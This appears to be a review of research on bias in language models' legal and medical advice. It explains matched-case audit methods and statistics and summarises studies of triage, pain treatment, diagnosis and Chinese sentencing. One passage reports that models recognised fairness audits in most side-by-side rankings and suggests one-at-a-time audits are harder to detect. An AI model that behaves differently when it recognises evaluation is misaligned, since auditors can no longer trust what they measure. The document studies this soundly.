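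More recent models still tend to name some authority when the right one is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six language models passages from US court opinions and asked which holding (the rule a court laid down) each passage was citing. For 1,670 passages, the options didn't include the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 38% of these passages, and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, did so in 86%. Demir used mostly cheap models with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may make this mistake less often. The wrong options came from other cases and weren't selected for being overruled, so the result concerns overconfidence, which would make an outdated claim harder to catch but doesn't produce one by itself.

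### A change in Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, early 2026) comes closer to measuring whether models recall old law. It tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 short cases. Fifty cases tested long-established contract doctrine. The other ten depended on a 2018 Indian amendment about specific performance, a court order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges used to have discretion over whether to grant it, and the amendment made it the normal remedy, with some exceptions.

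| System | Established doctrine (50 cases) | 2018 amendment (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 92% | 70% |
| Perplexity | 80% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 72% | 50% |

All three systems did 20 to 22 points worse on the amended law. John and colleagues suspect "precedent overfitting", in which the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the few that came after, as with the 70 passages in a hundred on lung tests. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm this, because they could not see inside the models or tell how the systems ranked any retrieved pages.

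The scores also leave room for doubt, because the cases on the 2018 amendment may simply have been harder. Each group had only ten cases, so one answer is worth ten points. On the weakest of the five groups testing established doctrine, which covered damages and contract terms, each system got only one more case right than it did on the amendment.

The two errors the paper describes in detail also differ in kind. Meta AI gave an outdated answer when it treated as settled whether the amendment applies to older contracts, although the Supreme Court had recalled its 2022 ruling on the point in 2024. Perplexity was asked about a buyer who had hired a replacement without warning the seller. It invented a seven-day period for the seller to put things right, which no old judgment would have supplied. The amended law requires 30 days' written notice. Perplexity searches the web before it answers,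 so access to current law did not prevent the mistake.

Users could not have identified the wrong answers from the systems' stated confidence. The researchers asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each verdict. Meta AI gave a 9 or 10 for all 19 of its wrong answers, Perplexity for 9 of its 14, and ChatGPT for 4 of its 7. The prompt told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which probably raised the scores.

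The old rule on specific performance gave judges discretion over all buyers and sellers, so repeating it is not in itself historical bias. But if old judgments do outweigh a newer statute, they could also outweigh a statute that ended unequal treatment. A direct test would use a rule that lawmakers changed for that reason, such as California's ban on reducing damages for lost earnings because of gender. A researcher could ask a chatbot to value the claim of an injured girl in Los Angeles. If it lowered the figure because women earn less, a California lawyer could tell from that answer alone that it was both outdated and biased.

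## How matched cases reveal bias that no single answer shows

An answer can also be biased even if a specialist would find nothing wrong with it, and only comparing answers to matched cases reveals the bias. Suppose two patients who differ only in race each describe a day of dull stomach pain and a slight fever. A chatbot suggests that one see a doctor tomorrow and tells the other to go to the emergency department tonight. A doctor who read either answer alone might accept it. But if the chatbot's advice keeps differing by race in such matched cases, it is biased.

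### Building a matched pair

In a matched-case audit, the researcher usually sends each version of the case to the model in a separate conversation, with the same question and settings. Economists developed the method to test employers by sending out résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Arcuschin and colleagues use a similar comparison to search for unverbalized biases.

Matching makes small differences easier to detect, because real groups of people differ in many ways at once. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring study of 11 models. A standard measure that compares groups' selection rates gave results too imprecise for strong conclusions. When the researchers changed only the names and pronouns in the same applications, the models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men.

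Matched cases can accidentally differ in more than the trait being tested. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a short description of a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that 20.3% of 5,400 answers from six models changed. But the description also included an age, which was 45 unless the question opened with a different one, so a question about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old. Some answers may have changed because the case no longer made sense.

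The attribute that differs between matched cases must also be irrelevant to the right answer. Race should not affect where someone with stomach pain is told to seek care tonight, but sex might, because the patient could be pregnant. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists in advance the combinations of attribute and decision where a difference could be medically justified, and excludes them from claims of bias.

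### Telling the model who the patient is

The simplest way to signal race is a label, such as "a 45-year-old Black woman". A researcher can instead use a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a detail of the person's life. Few people state their race when they ask about a stomach ache, so indirect cues are often more realistic. They may also lead to a different answer, because post-training teaches models to be careful about race and sex, and a label makes the need for that care obvious.

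In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions that invited a stereotype but that the text didn't answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, declined to answer when the text called someone Muslim or named him Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when the text said that he prayed five times a day. Across the open models they tested, details like this produced over six times as much bias as labels did. They could not run the test for race because people didn't agree closely enough on which race any of the proposed details suggested.

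Different cues to the same race can produce opposite results. In Törnberg (2026), *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 19 models judged whether people were hireable. Black names raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 percentage points on average. In a separate experiment, rewriting a text in African American Vernacular English lowered that share by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the kind of bias that auditors check most often. Part of the dialect gap could be a penalty for informal writing, which might hurt applicants of any race. For gender, *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that signing a prompt with a man's or a woman's name had almost no effect, but wording associated with men or women did have one.

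The largest comparison of cues covers medical and legal advice. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked, for example, whether unexplained weight loss needs a doctor, whether an employer who doesn't pay overtime is breaking the law, and what salary to request. The right answers did not depend on the user's race or gender. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues for race pointed in clearly opposite directions. An audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with most of the other cues about which race the model favoured 32.4% of the time. (The majority of cues could be wrong too, so this is a rate of disagreement and not of error.)

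Models often miss indirect cues to a user's race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. An audit that uses names and finds no difference may therefore have tested a model that usually didn't connect the names with a race.

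Models can also respond to a cue without associating it with race. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user writing in African American dialect was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. People who write in the dialect get different advice whether or not the model associates the dialect with race, but this result is weak evidence that the model treats Black users differently when they write in standard English.

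Each name also suggests a social class and perhaps an age or religion, so an audit that uses one name per group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, most of one model's small shift came from a single comparison name, Greg Baker. A good audit uses several names per group and more than one kind of cue, and reports the result for each.

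### How often answers change anyway

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so some answers will differ between two patients even if race has no effect. An auditor therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how often answers differ when the case stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it for a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions. The runs disagreed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

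The floor also depends on the model and its settings. Across six models, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to zero removed it for three of the four models the researchers ran locally, but a model they accessed over the internet still changed 2.3% of its decisions. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor on the system under test. Without that measurement, the 20.3% that Purkayastha and colleagues found is hard to interpret.

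It is tempting to subtract the floor from the rate of change and call the rest bias, but this badly understates a real gap. Suppose a model sends a white patient to the emergency department with probability p and an otherwise identical Black patient with probability q. Their answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If the model instead answers the same prompt twice, its answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the white patient and 2q(1 − q) for the Black patient. Combining these gives

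rate of change between the patients = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)².

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the floors are 48% and 50%, and the two patients' answers differ 50% of the time. The ten-point gap in care raises the rate of change only one point above the average floor, so a rate close to the floor is not evidence that a model is fair.

### A gap that the rate of change hides

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 different cases of stomach pain, each in two versions, and gets these results:

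| | Black patient sent to emergency | Black patient told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| White patient sent to emergency | 400 | 60 |
| White patient told to wait | 30 | 510 |

The answer changes in 90 pairs, or 9%. If the noise floor is 8.7%, chance alone would produce about 87 changes, and an auditor who stopped there would see nothing unusual. But in 60 of the 90 pairs the model sent only the white patient to emergency, and in 30 it sent only the Black patient. If race made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, 45 each way. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. It ignores the 910 pairs in which both patients got the same advice and calculates

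(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10.

If race had no effect, a result at least this large would occur in about two audits in a thousand (p ≈ 0.002). The model sent 46% of the white patients and 43% of the Black patients to emergency, a gap of three percentage points. Under the formula above, the same gap in every case would add 0.03², or 0.0009, to the rate of change. That is about one extra changed pair in 1,000, too few for any auditor to notice.

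The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten cases run 100 times each also make 1,000 pairs, but they cover only ten situations. If an audit counts each of its six cases as one observation, its p-value cannot go below 0.031 (2 ÷ 2⁶), however many times the researcher reruns them. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model that sent too few Black patients to emergency care for stomach pain and too many for headaches could show no overall gap, so an auditor should also check each condition separately.

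### Many comparisons, and findings of no difference

Looking at each condition separately creates another problem, because some comparisons will look significant by chance. With 36 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84% even if the model treats everyone alike. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0014 here. The stomach-pain result would narrowly miss that threshold if it were one of the 36. A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Törnberg used it on 2,964 tests of names, and 116 passed. Without the correction, about 148 would have passed the 5% threshold by chance alone.

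Any such correction also makes real gaps easier to miss. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) warn in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that researchers routinely report a non-significant result as "no difference", when they may only have had too little data. If the stomach-pain audit had used 100 pairs, with six changes against Black patients and three against white patients, the gap would still be three points, but p would be about 0.5.

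An equivalence test can show that a gap is too small to matter. The researcher first sets a limit, say five percentage points in either direction, and then tests whether the gap is within it. At the usual 5% level, the gap passes if the 90% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely within the limit. For the audit with 1,000 pairs, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the gap is statistically significant but smaller than five points. For the audit with 100 pairs, it runs from about −1.9 to 7.9 points, so the audit can't establish whether there is a gap or whether it is smaller than five points.

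The result depends heavily on the bounds, so researchers should set and defend them before they see the data. With a bound of five percentage points, a loss of up to 50 emergency referrals per 1,000 Black patients would count as negligible, and many doctors would disagree.

### When the audit affects the result

The form of the question can also affect how biased a model looks. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among applicants whose requests differed only in the name, the racial gap was $36. It rose to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious.

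Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They chose their main test before collecting data and sent 40,726 requests to five models. The reversal did not appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, equivalence tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had found, but the ranking data for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule one out.

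A candidate's place in the list affected the rankings about as much as demographics did. Candidates listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. If an audit always listed the white patient first, researchers could mistake this advantage for racial bias, so they need to rotate the order.

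The models also seemed to detect the most obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four applications that differed only in names signalling different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical content. When given a single application, they never described the request as a fairness test, which suggests that audits that ask about one patient at a time are less likely to be detected.

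### Which answer was right, and where the gap came from

As with the imaginary hospital, the gap in the stomach-pain audit does not show which group got the better advice. A model that told everyone to wait would show no gap, even if half of them had appendicitis. To find such errors, an auditor needs doctors to judge what each patient should have been told. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that even these judgments may come from the health system whose unequal treatment prompted the audit.

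Nor does the split of 60 to 30 show that old medical text caused the gap, since prejudiced raters could have produced it too.

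## Differences in medical advice between matched patients

Most audits of medical advice report that it differs between groups. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed the earlier studies and called gender and racial bias pervasive. Yet a large and careful November 2026 audit of pain treatment found no sign that models treat minority patients or women worse. Much of this conflict arises because the audits give models different tasks.

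### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York published the largest audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different patient background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models changed their advice only occasionally, but they more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated.

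The income result matches human practice, in which poorer patients have long received less care, but the result for Black patients does not. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, summarise the audit as showing that models sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or invasive treatment more often than clinical reasoning supported. The best-documented failing of American doctors towards Black patients in pain is undertreatment. A model that recommends needless procedures hasn't copied that failing, although such procedures also harm people.

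The mental health result is harder to trace to historical text. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so older text links homosexuality with mental illness. Recent public health papers also make a link, because gay and transgender people have higher rates of depression, and some of those papers recommend screening. A model could have learned the association from either source.

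A follow-up that shares three authors with the *Nature Medicine* paper found a similar but much smaller tendency. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 stomach and bowel cases, each with one of 33 patient backgrounds or none. The odds that a model recommended a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for unhoused Black patients as for patients with no stated background, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the models referred 20% of patients with no stated background, they would refer about 29% of unhoused Black patients and 27% of low-income patients. Unhoused patients of every race got more referrals, so race doesn't explain the increase. Some of the extra referrals may be good advice, since unhoused people have high rates of mental illness.

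Another audit suggests that a patient's social situation affects models' recommendations more than race does. Young and Matthews describe this audit, in which Jarrett and colleagues compared the priority that models gave emergency patients with what later happened to those patients. Mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use changed the priority in harmful ways, while mentioning race, language or insurance status did not.

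Chinese models show some of the same patterns. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave three of them 19 cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 cases, at least one of these changes moved the experts' preferred diagnosis up or down the models' lists, mostly without favouring any group. But the models were more likely to recommend pain medication for men, consistent with the American emergency department study, where women got fewer painkillers. The models also recommended transfer to another hospital more often for patients who were poor, uninsured or from an ethnic minority. Liu and colleagues read this as a possible refusal to treat, though a transfer could also be a way to get the patient better care.

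### The patients that models invent

Some of the most striking figures come from studies that don't measure advice at all. In 2024 Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write cases of patients with particular diseases, and compared the invented patients with real ones. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated this with two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They used 18 diseases and ten prompts, ran each prompt 100 times on each model, and collected 36,000 cases. Their measure is

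misrepresentation = group's share of the invented patients − group's share of real US patients.

If 60% of a model's HIV patients are Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the model overrepresents Black patients by 20 percentage points. Across 18 diseases, the median overrepresentation of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini, 31 for DeepSeek-R1 and 15 for GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 diseases for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4.

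The models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex gets a disease more often. One would expect both results if a model asked 100 separate times for one case gave the most typical patient each time. In a sample of 20 of its chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a patient from that group, without citing any figures. Each choice is defensible, but students who learned from all 100 cases would form a badly distorted idea of who gets the disease.

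This exaggerates real differences in disease rates, so it matches stereotypes in medical teaching rather than a known gap in treatment. It could still affect care if a model that associates sarcoidosis with Black patients is less likely to suggest it for white patients, but Docking and colleagues did not test that.

Earlier models sometimes added stereotyped details to real cases. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, found that in 16 of 200 reports, GPT-3.5 introduced bias when it restated the patient's information. For one Black man, it made up a safari trip to South Africa. As Young and Matthews note, the same research found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients. This matches human practice, as hospitals have spent more on white patients than on others with the same needs.

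Models also reveal associations when asked to choose between two groups. Wang and colleagues asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity, and stated that the children were equal in everything except one characteristic, such as race or family income. The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white one in most comparisons. Obesity rates in the United States are higher among children in these groups, so the models may have ignored the statement that the children were otherwise equal and based their predictions on group averages.

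The models' answers about rural and urban children offer a rare clue to where such associations come from. Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, although every prompt was in English. The relation between obesity and urban life varies by country, so the models might differ in this way if each had learned from its own country's literature. Differences in post-training could also explain the pattern.

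Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, gave four models 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis. The cases didn't mention the patient's sex, and the models had to guess it. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini guessed female 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four models always guessed female for psychiatry cases and male for cardiology cases. The cardiology guesses match an old view of heart disease as a man's problem, which has contributed to late diagnosis in women.

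But the forced choice exaggerates the problem. When the models could decline to choose, gpt-4o-mini declined in every case and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so a result described as "always" may refer to a single heart patient.

### When the diagnosis is unclear

In a more relevant experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues told the models the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. They ran each case ten times for each sex and combined the answers into one list for men and one for women. The two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. This sounds alarming, but a single substitution is enough to count as a difference. The researchers also measured overlap as

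overlap = diagnoses on both lists ÷ diagnoses on either list,

so two lists of five that share four diagnoses score 4/6, or 0.67. The average for gpt-4o-mini was 0.66.

The experiment compared men's lists with women's but never compared two sets of men's lists, so it doesn't show how much the lists differ by chance. Chance probably explains a good part of the difference. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between men's and women's lists for gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.76 to 0.50. Raising the temperature makes answers more random, but it should not make the patient's sex more relevant. The paper also doesn't report which diagnoses men and women gained or lost, so readers can't tell whether the changes match the way doctors have treated women.

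*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that noise can't explain. The researchers wrote clear descriptions of anorexia and vaguer ones that left room for other diagnoses, and attached them to patients who differed in race, sex, age, income, command of English and place of residence. Ten models from five developers were asked to name the most likely diagnosis. In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was.

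In the vague cases, the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients with the same symptoms. They diagnosed anorexia in 25.4% of white patients, 15.6% of Black patients, 7.4% of Latino patients and 46.4% of Asian patients. The rate of depression diagnoses was 2.5 times as high for Black patients as for white patients; the "over 6 times more likely" in the paper's abstract is a ratio of odds. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients. When the researchers reran part of the test with eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same.

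Clinicians have long pictured anorexia as an illness of thin, affluent white girls and missed it in others. The models' results for Black, Latino and low-income patients are in the direction expected from this bias. The results for Asian patients are not, nor are the results by sex, since the models diagnosed anorexia in 29.8% of male patients and only 17.5% of female patients. Latino men were an exception to the higher rate among men, with seven anorexia diagnoses in 720 answers.

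It is also unclear which patients got the better diagnosis. In one vague version, the patient has a flat mood after a stressful event and "denies preoccupation with food or weight". Depression is a reasonable reading, so the models may have given Black patients a better diagnosis than white patients. All the vague cases used one of three clinical texts, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. Even so, the same models with the same labels showed a very large gap when the symptoms were vague and none when they were clear.

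### One doubting sentence

Huang and colleagues changed how the doctor wrote about the patient. Clinicians wrote neutral notes about four patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then swapped in up to 21 pieces of stigmatizing language, seven each expressing doubt, casting blame and maligning the patient, and left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. They made 128 versions of each note, with different names, ages and other personal details. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in early 2026.

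The models chose among four treatments. For the man with sickle cell disease, an anti-inflammatory injection scored 0, either of two smaller opioid doses scored 50, and a larger opioid dose scored 100, so a lower average score meant less intensive care. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language, though some models' choices changed little for particular diseases. A single stigmatizing sentence lowered the scores by a statistically significant amount, and they fell further with four sentences and again with seven.

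Treatment scores fell most when the note included doubts about the patient's symptoms. Fibromyalgia was the most affected of the four conditions, probably because no test can confirm it and the model has little evidence besides the patient's account, which those doubts undermine.

Huang and colleagues also had the models fill in a clinician questionnaire about how much they respected the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate or ignore advice. The scores got worse for every model and every disease. They infer that the model's internal picture of the patient is damaged even when its treatment choice is fair. A simpler reading is that the model repeated the note's implication that the patient exaggerates.

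The wording of the notes had much larger effects than the patient's name, age, sex or race. Huang and colleagues compared these effects using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 when two things are unrelated to 1 when one fully determines the other. They conclude that current models are fairly robust to demographic labels and that biased wording is now the main danger. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because altering 21 phrases changes far more of a note than altering one word for race.

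The stigmatizing language also changed the facts a little. It described frequent overuse of oxycodone rather than an occasional need for extra, and a careful doctor might well respond to that difference. More treatment also isn't always better, especially with opioids. But these objections apply more to language that blames the patient than to language that doubts him, since a patient who "is insisting" that his pain is a 10 has still reported a 10.

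Earlier experiments found that physicians who read stigmatizing notes also treat patients less aggressively. This is the closest match between models and human clinicians in any of these studies. The models may have learned from medical text that weaker treatment tends to follow notes that express doubt about a patient, or they may treat the doctor's implications as true, as many readers would.

Doubt expressed in doctors' notes can produce a racial gap in a model's recommendations even if the model ignores race. Suppose a model recommends full treatment for 60% of patients with neutral notes and 40% of patients whose notes express doubt about them. If doctors write such doubting notes about 20% of Black patients and 10% of white patients, the model will recommend full treatment for 56% of Black patients and 58% of white patients. An audit that changed only the patient's stated race would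 find no difference.

Asking the models to rewrite the notes first reduced the bias only a little. Huang and colleagues took the most affected model for each disease, gave it definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, and told it to rewrite the note neutrally while keeping all the clinical information. The model then chose a treatment from the rewritten note. Increasing the model's reasoning and leaving the note unchanged worked better, but did not remove the bias. Reasoning helped much less with the most heavily stigmatizing notes, and hardly at all for Gemini on the cirrhosis case.

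According to Huang and colleagues, the failure occurs because models have difficulty recognising the stigmatizing language that influences them. A biased note may also have lost information that a neutral version needs. One of their biased notes records "poor effort with range of motion testing", while the neutral version records that discomfort limited the test. A model can make the biased sentence more polite, but it cannot recover the missing fact that the patient was in pain.

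### Pain cases without a detectable gap

Young and Matthews looked in language models for the racial gap seen in human clinicians' treatment of pain and didn't find it. Their main study used 50 cases written by a clinician for Q-Pain, an existing set of test questions, and six of their own. Each case appeared with patients of four races and both sexes. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, and the researchers compared the results for each patient with those for a white man with the same case. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Beam, an open model released in October 2026.

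Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. There is good evidence of equal treatment for pain ratings, because equivalence tests on the Q-Pain cases showed that every gap was within about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, far too little to matter to a patient.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The tests could rule out a gap of five percentage points in high-dose recommendations for only 118 of 238 comparisons. The smallest gap they could rule out for all 238 was about 16 points, and a hospital where Black patients were 16 points less likely to be given opioids would have a serious problem. An earlier round with four models and six cases could not rule out gaps of 20 points.

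Recommendations varied widely between models. When the patient was a white man, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and the smallest Llama model in 93%. The same Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial service ran it than when the researchers ran a compressed copy on their own computer. For these patients, the hospital's choice of software would matter far more than their race. That choice could also create a racial gap by itself if hospitals with mostly Black patients happened to choose a model that recommends the high dose less often.

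An audit can miss bias if its cases include the patient's own pain rating, as they did in the pilot round. Two of the four models repeated that rating in every answer, and the other two did so in 61% and 83% of answers. A model that copies the patient's rating cannot rate one group's pain lower, so Young and Matthews removed the ratings. Real patients usually do give a rating, though, and a model that accepts it avoids a mistake that clinicians in the human studies often made.

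An unrelated group, also led by a researcher named Young, had already reported a similar result for GPT-4 and Gemini. They took 40 real hospital cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache and muscle or joint pain, and changed the patient's race and sex to make 480 versions for each model. Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or the choice, order and dose of opioids. As Young and Matthews point out, that study did not measure how often the models' answers changed even when race and sex stayed the same, so it is hard to know how large a gap it could have missed.

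### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. Q-Pain found significant differences in treatment between groups with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which lacked modern post-training. Current models show no such differences on the same 50 cases, but they still show bias in other tasks. GPT-4 showed no differences on the pain cases but still generated stereotyped patients, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generated even more stereotyped ones. The models that responded to one doubting sentence were also newer than most of those in the pain audit.

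The clarity of the case seems to matter more. In the eating disorder study, the racial gap appeared only when the symptoms were vague, and differences between models or statistical methods can't explain that. Many of the pain cases, such as a broken thigh bone, left little room for judgment. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain questions offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, and the facts of the case explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings. But clarity isn't the whole explanation, because several models gave the high dose only some of the time and still showed no detectable racial gap.

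The effect also depends on which patient characteristic the researchers change. Labels for race and sex had little effect in the pain audits and in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Homelessness, low income, psychiatric history and a doctor's doubts had larger or more consistent effects. Post-training may have made models much more careful with the characteristics that discrimination law protects than with the others. Some of the others are also medically relevant, which makes it harder to say how much of the difference in advice is unfair. For example, a doctor may have good reason to consider how a homeless patient will store insulin.

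Stricter statistics explain only some of the conflict. They weaken the finding that diagnosis lists differ by sex, since that study had no noise floor. But Levartovsky and colleagues corrected for multiple testing and still found more mental health referrals, and the gaps in the eating disorder study are too large to be chance. Differences in sensitivity matter more. Omar and colleagues had 1.7 million answers and could detect very small differences, while Young and Matthews had 50 main cases and could miss a gap of several percentage points in opioid treatment. A rise in referrals from 20% to 27% would be statistically significant in a large audit but could go unnoticed in a study the size of Young and Matthews's. The two results could therefore both be consistent with a modest bias.

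### Results that favour Black patients

When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple testing within each model, six differences remained, and all favoured Black patients. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to white men. Three models rated some Black patients' pain higher by about 0.15 to 0.17 points. The expert who wrote the cases would have offered a low opioid dose in all 50, so offering opioids more often brought DeepSeek closer to the expert's advice.

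This is the opposite of the human pattern, so copying that pattern can't explain it. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that post-training teaches models to take extra care when a prompt states a patient's race. The shift was weaker when only a name signalled race. This fits their suggestion, but it could also be because models often fail to connect a name with a race.

Alternatively, the models may have learned the correction from medical literature. Journals have published papers on the undertreatment of Black patients' pain for decades, and a model trained on them might rate that pain higher to compensate. The history of medicine would then influence the model's advice without passing on its bias. Testing DeepSeek before post-training would help distinguish the explanations.

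## Differences in legal advice and sentencing between matched parties

A criminal sentence rarely has one right answer, because the law gives judges a range and careful judges differ within it, whereas doctors can often agree on how a patient should have been treated. Legal audits therefore mostly test whether a model treats similar cases the same way, and sometimes measure how far it departs from real judges' decisions.

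### Chinese judgments with one detail changed

In the largest of these audits, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, producing 177,100 versions. The changes covered 65 attributes, including the sex, ethnicity and savings of the defendant or victim, the level of the court and the judge's religion. The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then told 16 models to act as a Chinese judge and return a sentence without explanation.

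They used three measures. Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the detail changes. Bias means that the changes tend to go in one direction. To estimate it, they fitted

ln(months in prison + 1) = constant for each judgment + effect of the detail,

which compares each judgment only with other versions of itself. An effect of 0.10 means a sentence about 10% longer. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. If the real sentence is 150 months and a model gives men 100 months and women 200, the model is biased but equally inaccurate for both.

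Hu and colleagues ran 15 of the models at a temperature of zero. Changing a detail changed the sentence in 7.5% to 58.8% of cases, depending on the model, with a median of 17%. Some of this is probably noise, even at that setting. The bias results are less likely to be noise. Between 12 and 39 of the 65 attributes had a significant effect in each model, more than chance would explain for 14 of the 15 models. Fourteen models also showed imbalanced inaccuracy.

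Hu and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. One of their examples is that models generally treat women more leniently, but at least six models gave women sentences 4% to 11% longer than men's, and at least two gave them sentences about 3% shorter. At least six models gave ethnic minority defendants sentences 6% to 13% shorter than Han Chinese defendants, the opposite of what discrimination against minorities would produce. At least seven gave penniless defendants sentences 5% to 12% shorter than defendants with a million in savings. Their other example is that courts punish rural migrants more harshly, but for defendants from outside the area, two models gave slightly longer sentences and two gave slightly shorter ones.

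The effect of the court's level looks much more like something learned from judgments. At least 11 models gave sentences 2% to 10% longer when a high court heard the case instead of a primary court. Chinese high courts handle the more serious crimes, so they tend to give longer sentences. A model that raises the sentence for identical facts has apparently applied that correlation where it isn't relevant, although a human reader might also suspect that a case in a high court was worse than it sounded. This shows how a pattern in records can affect a decision, even though it doesn't put any group at a disadvantage.

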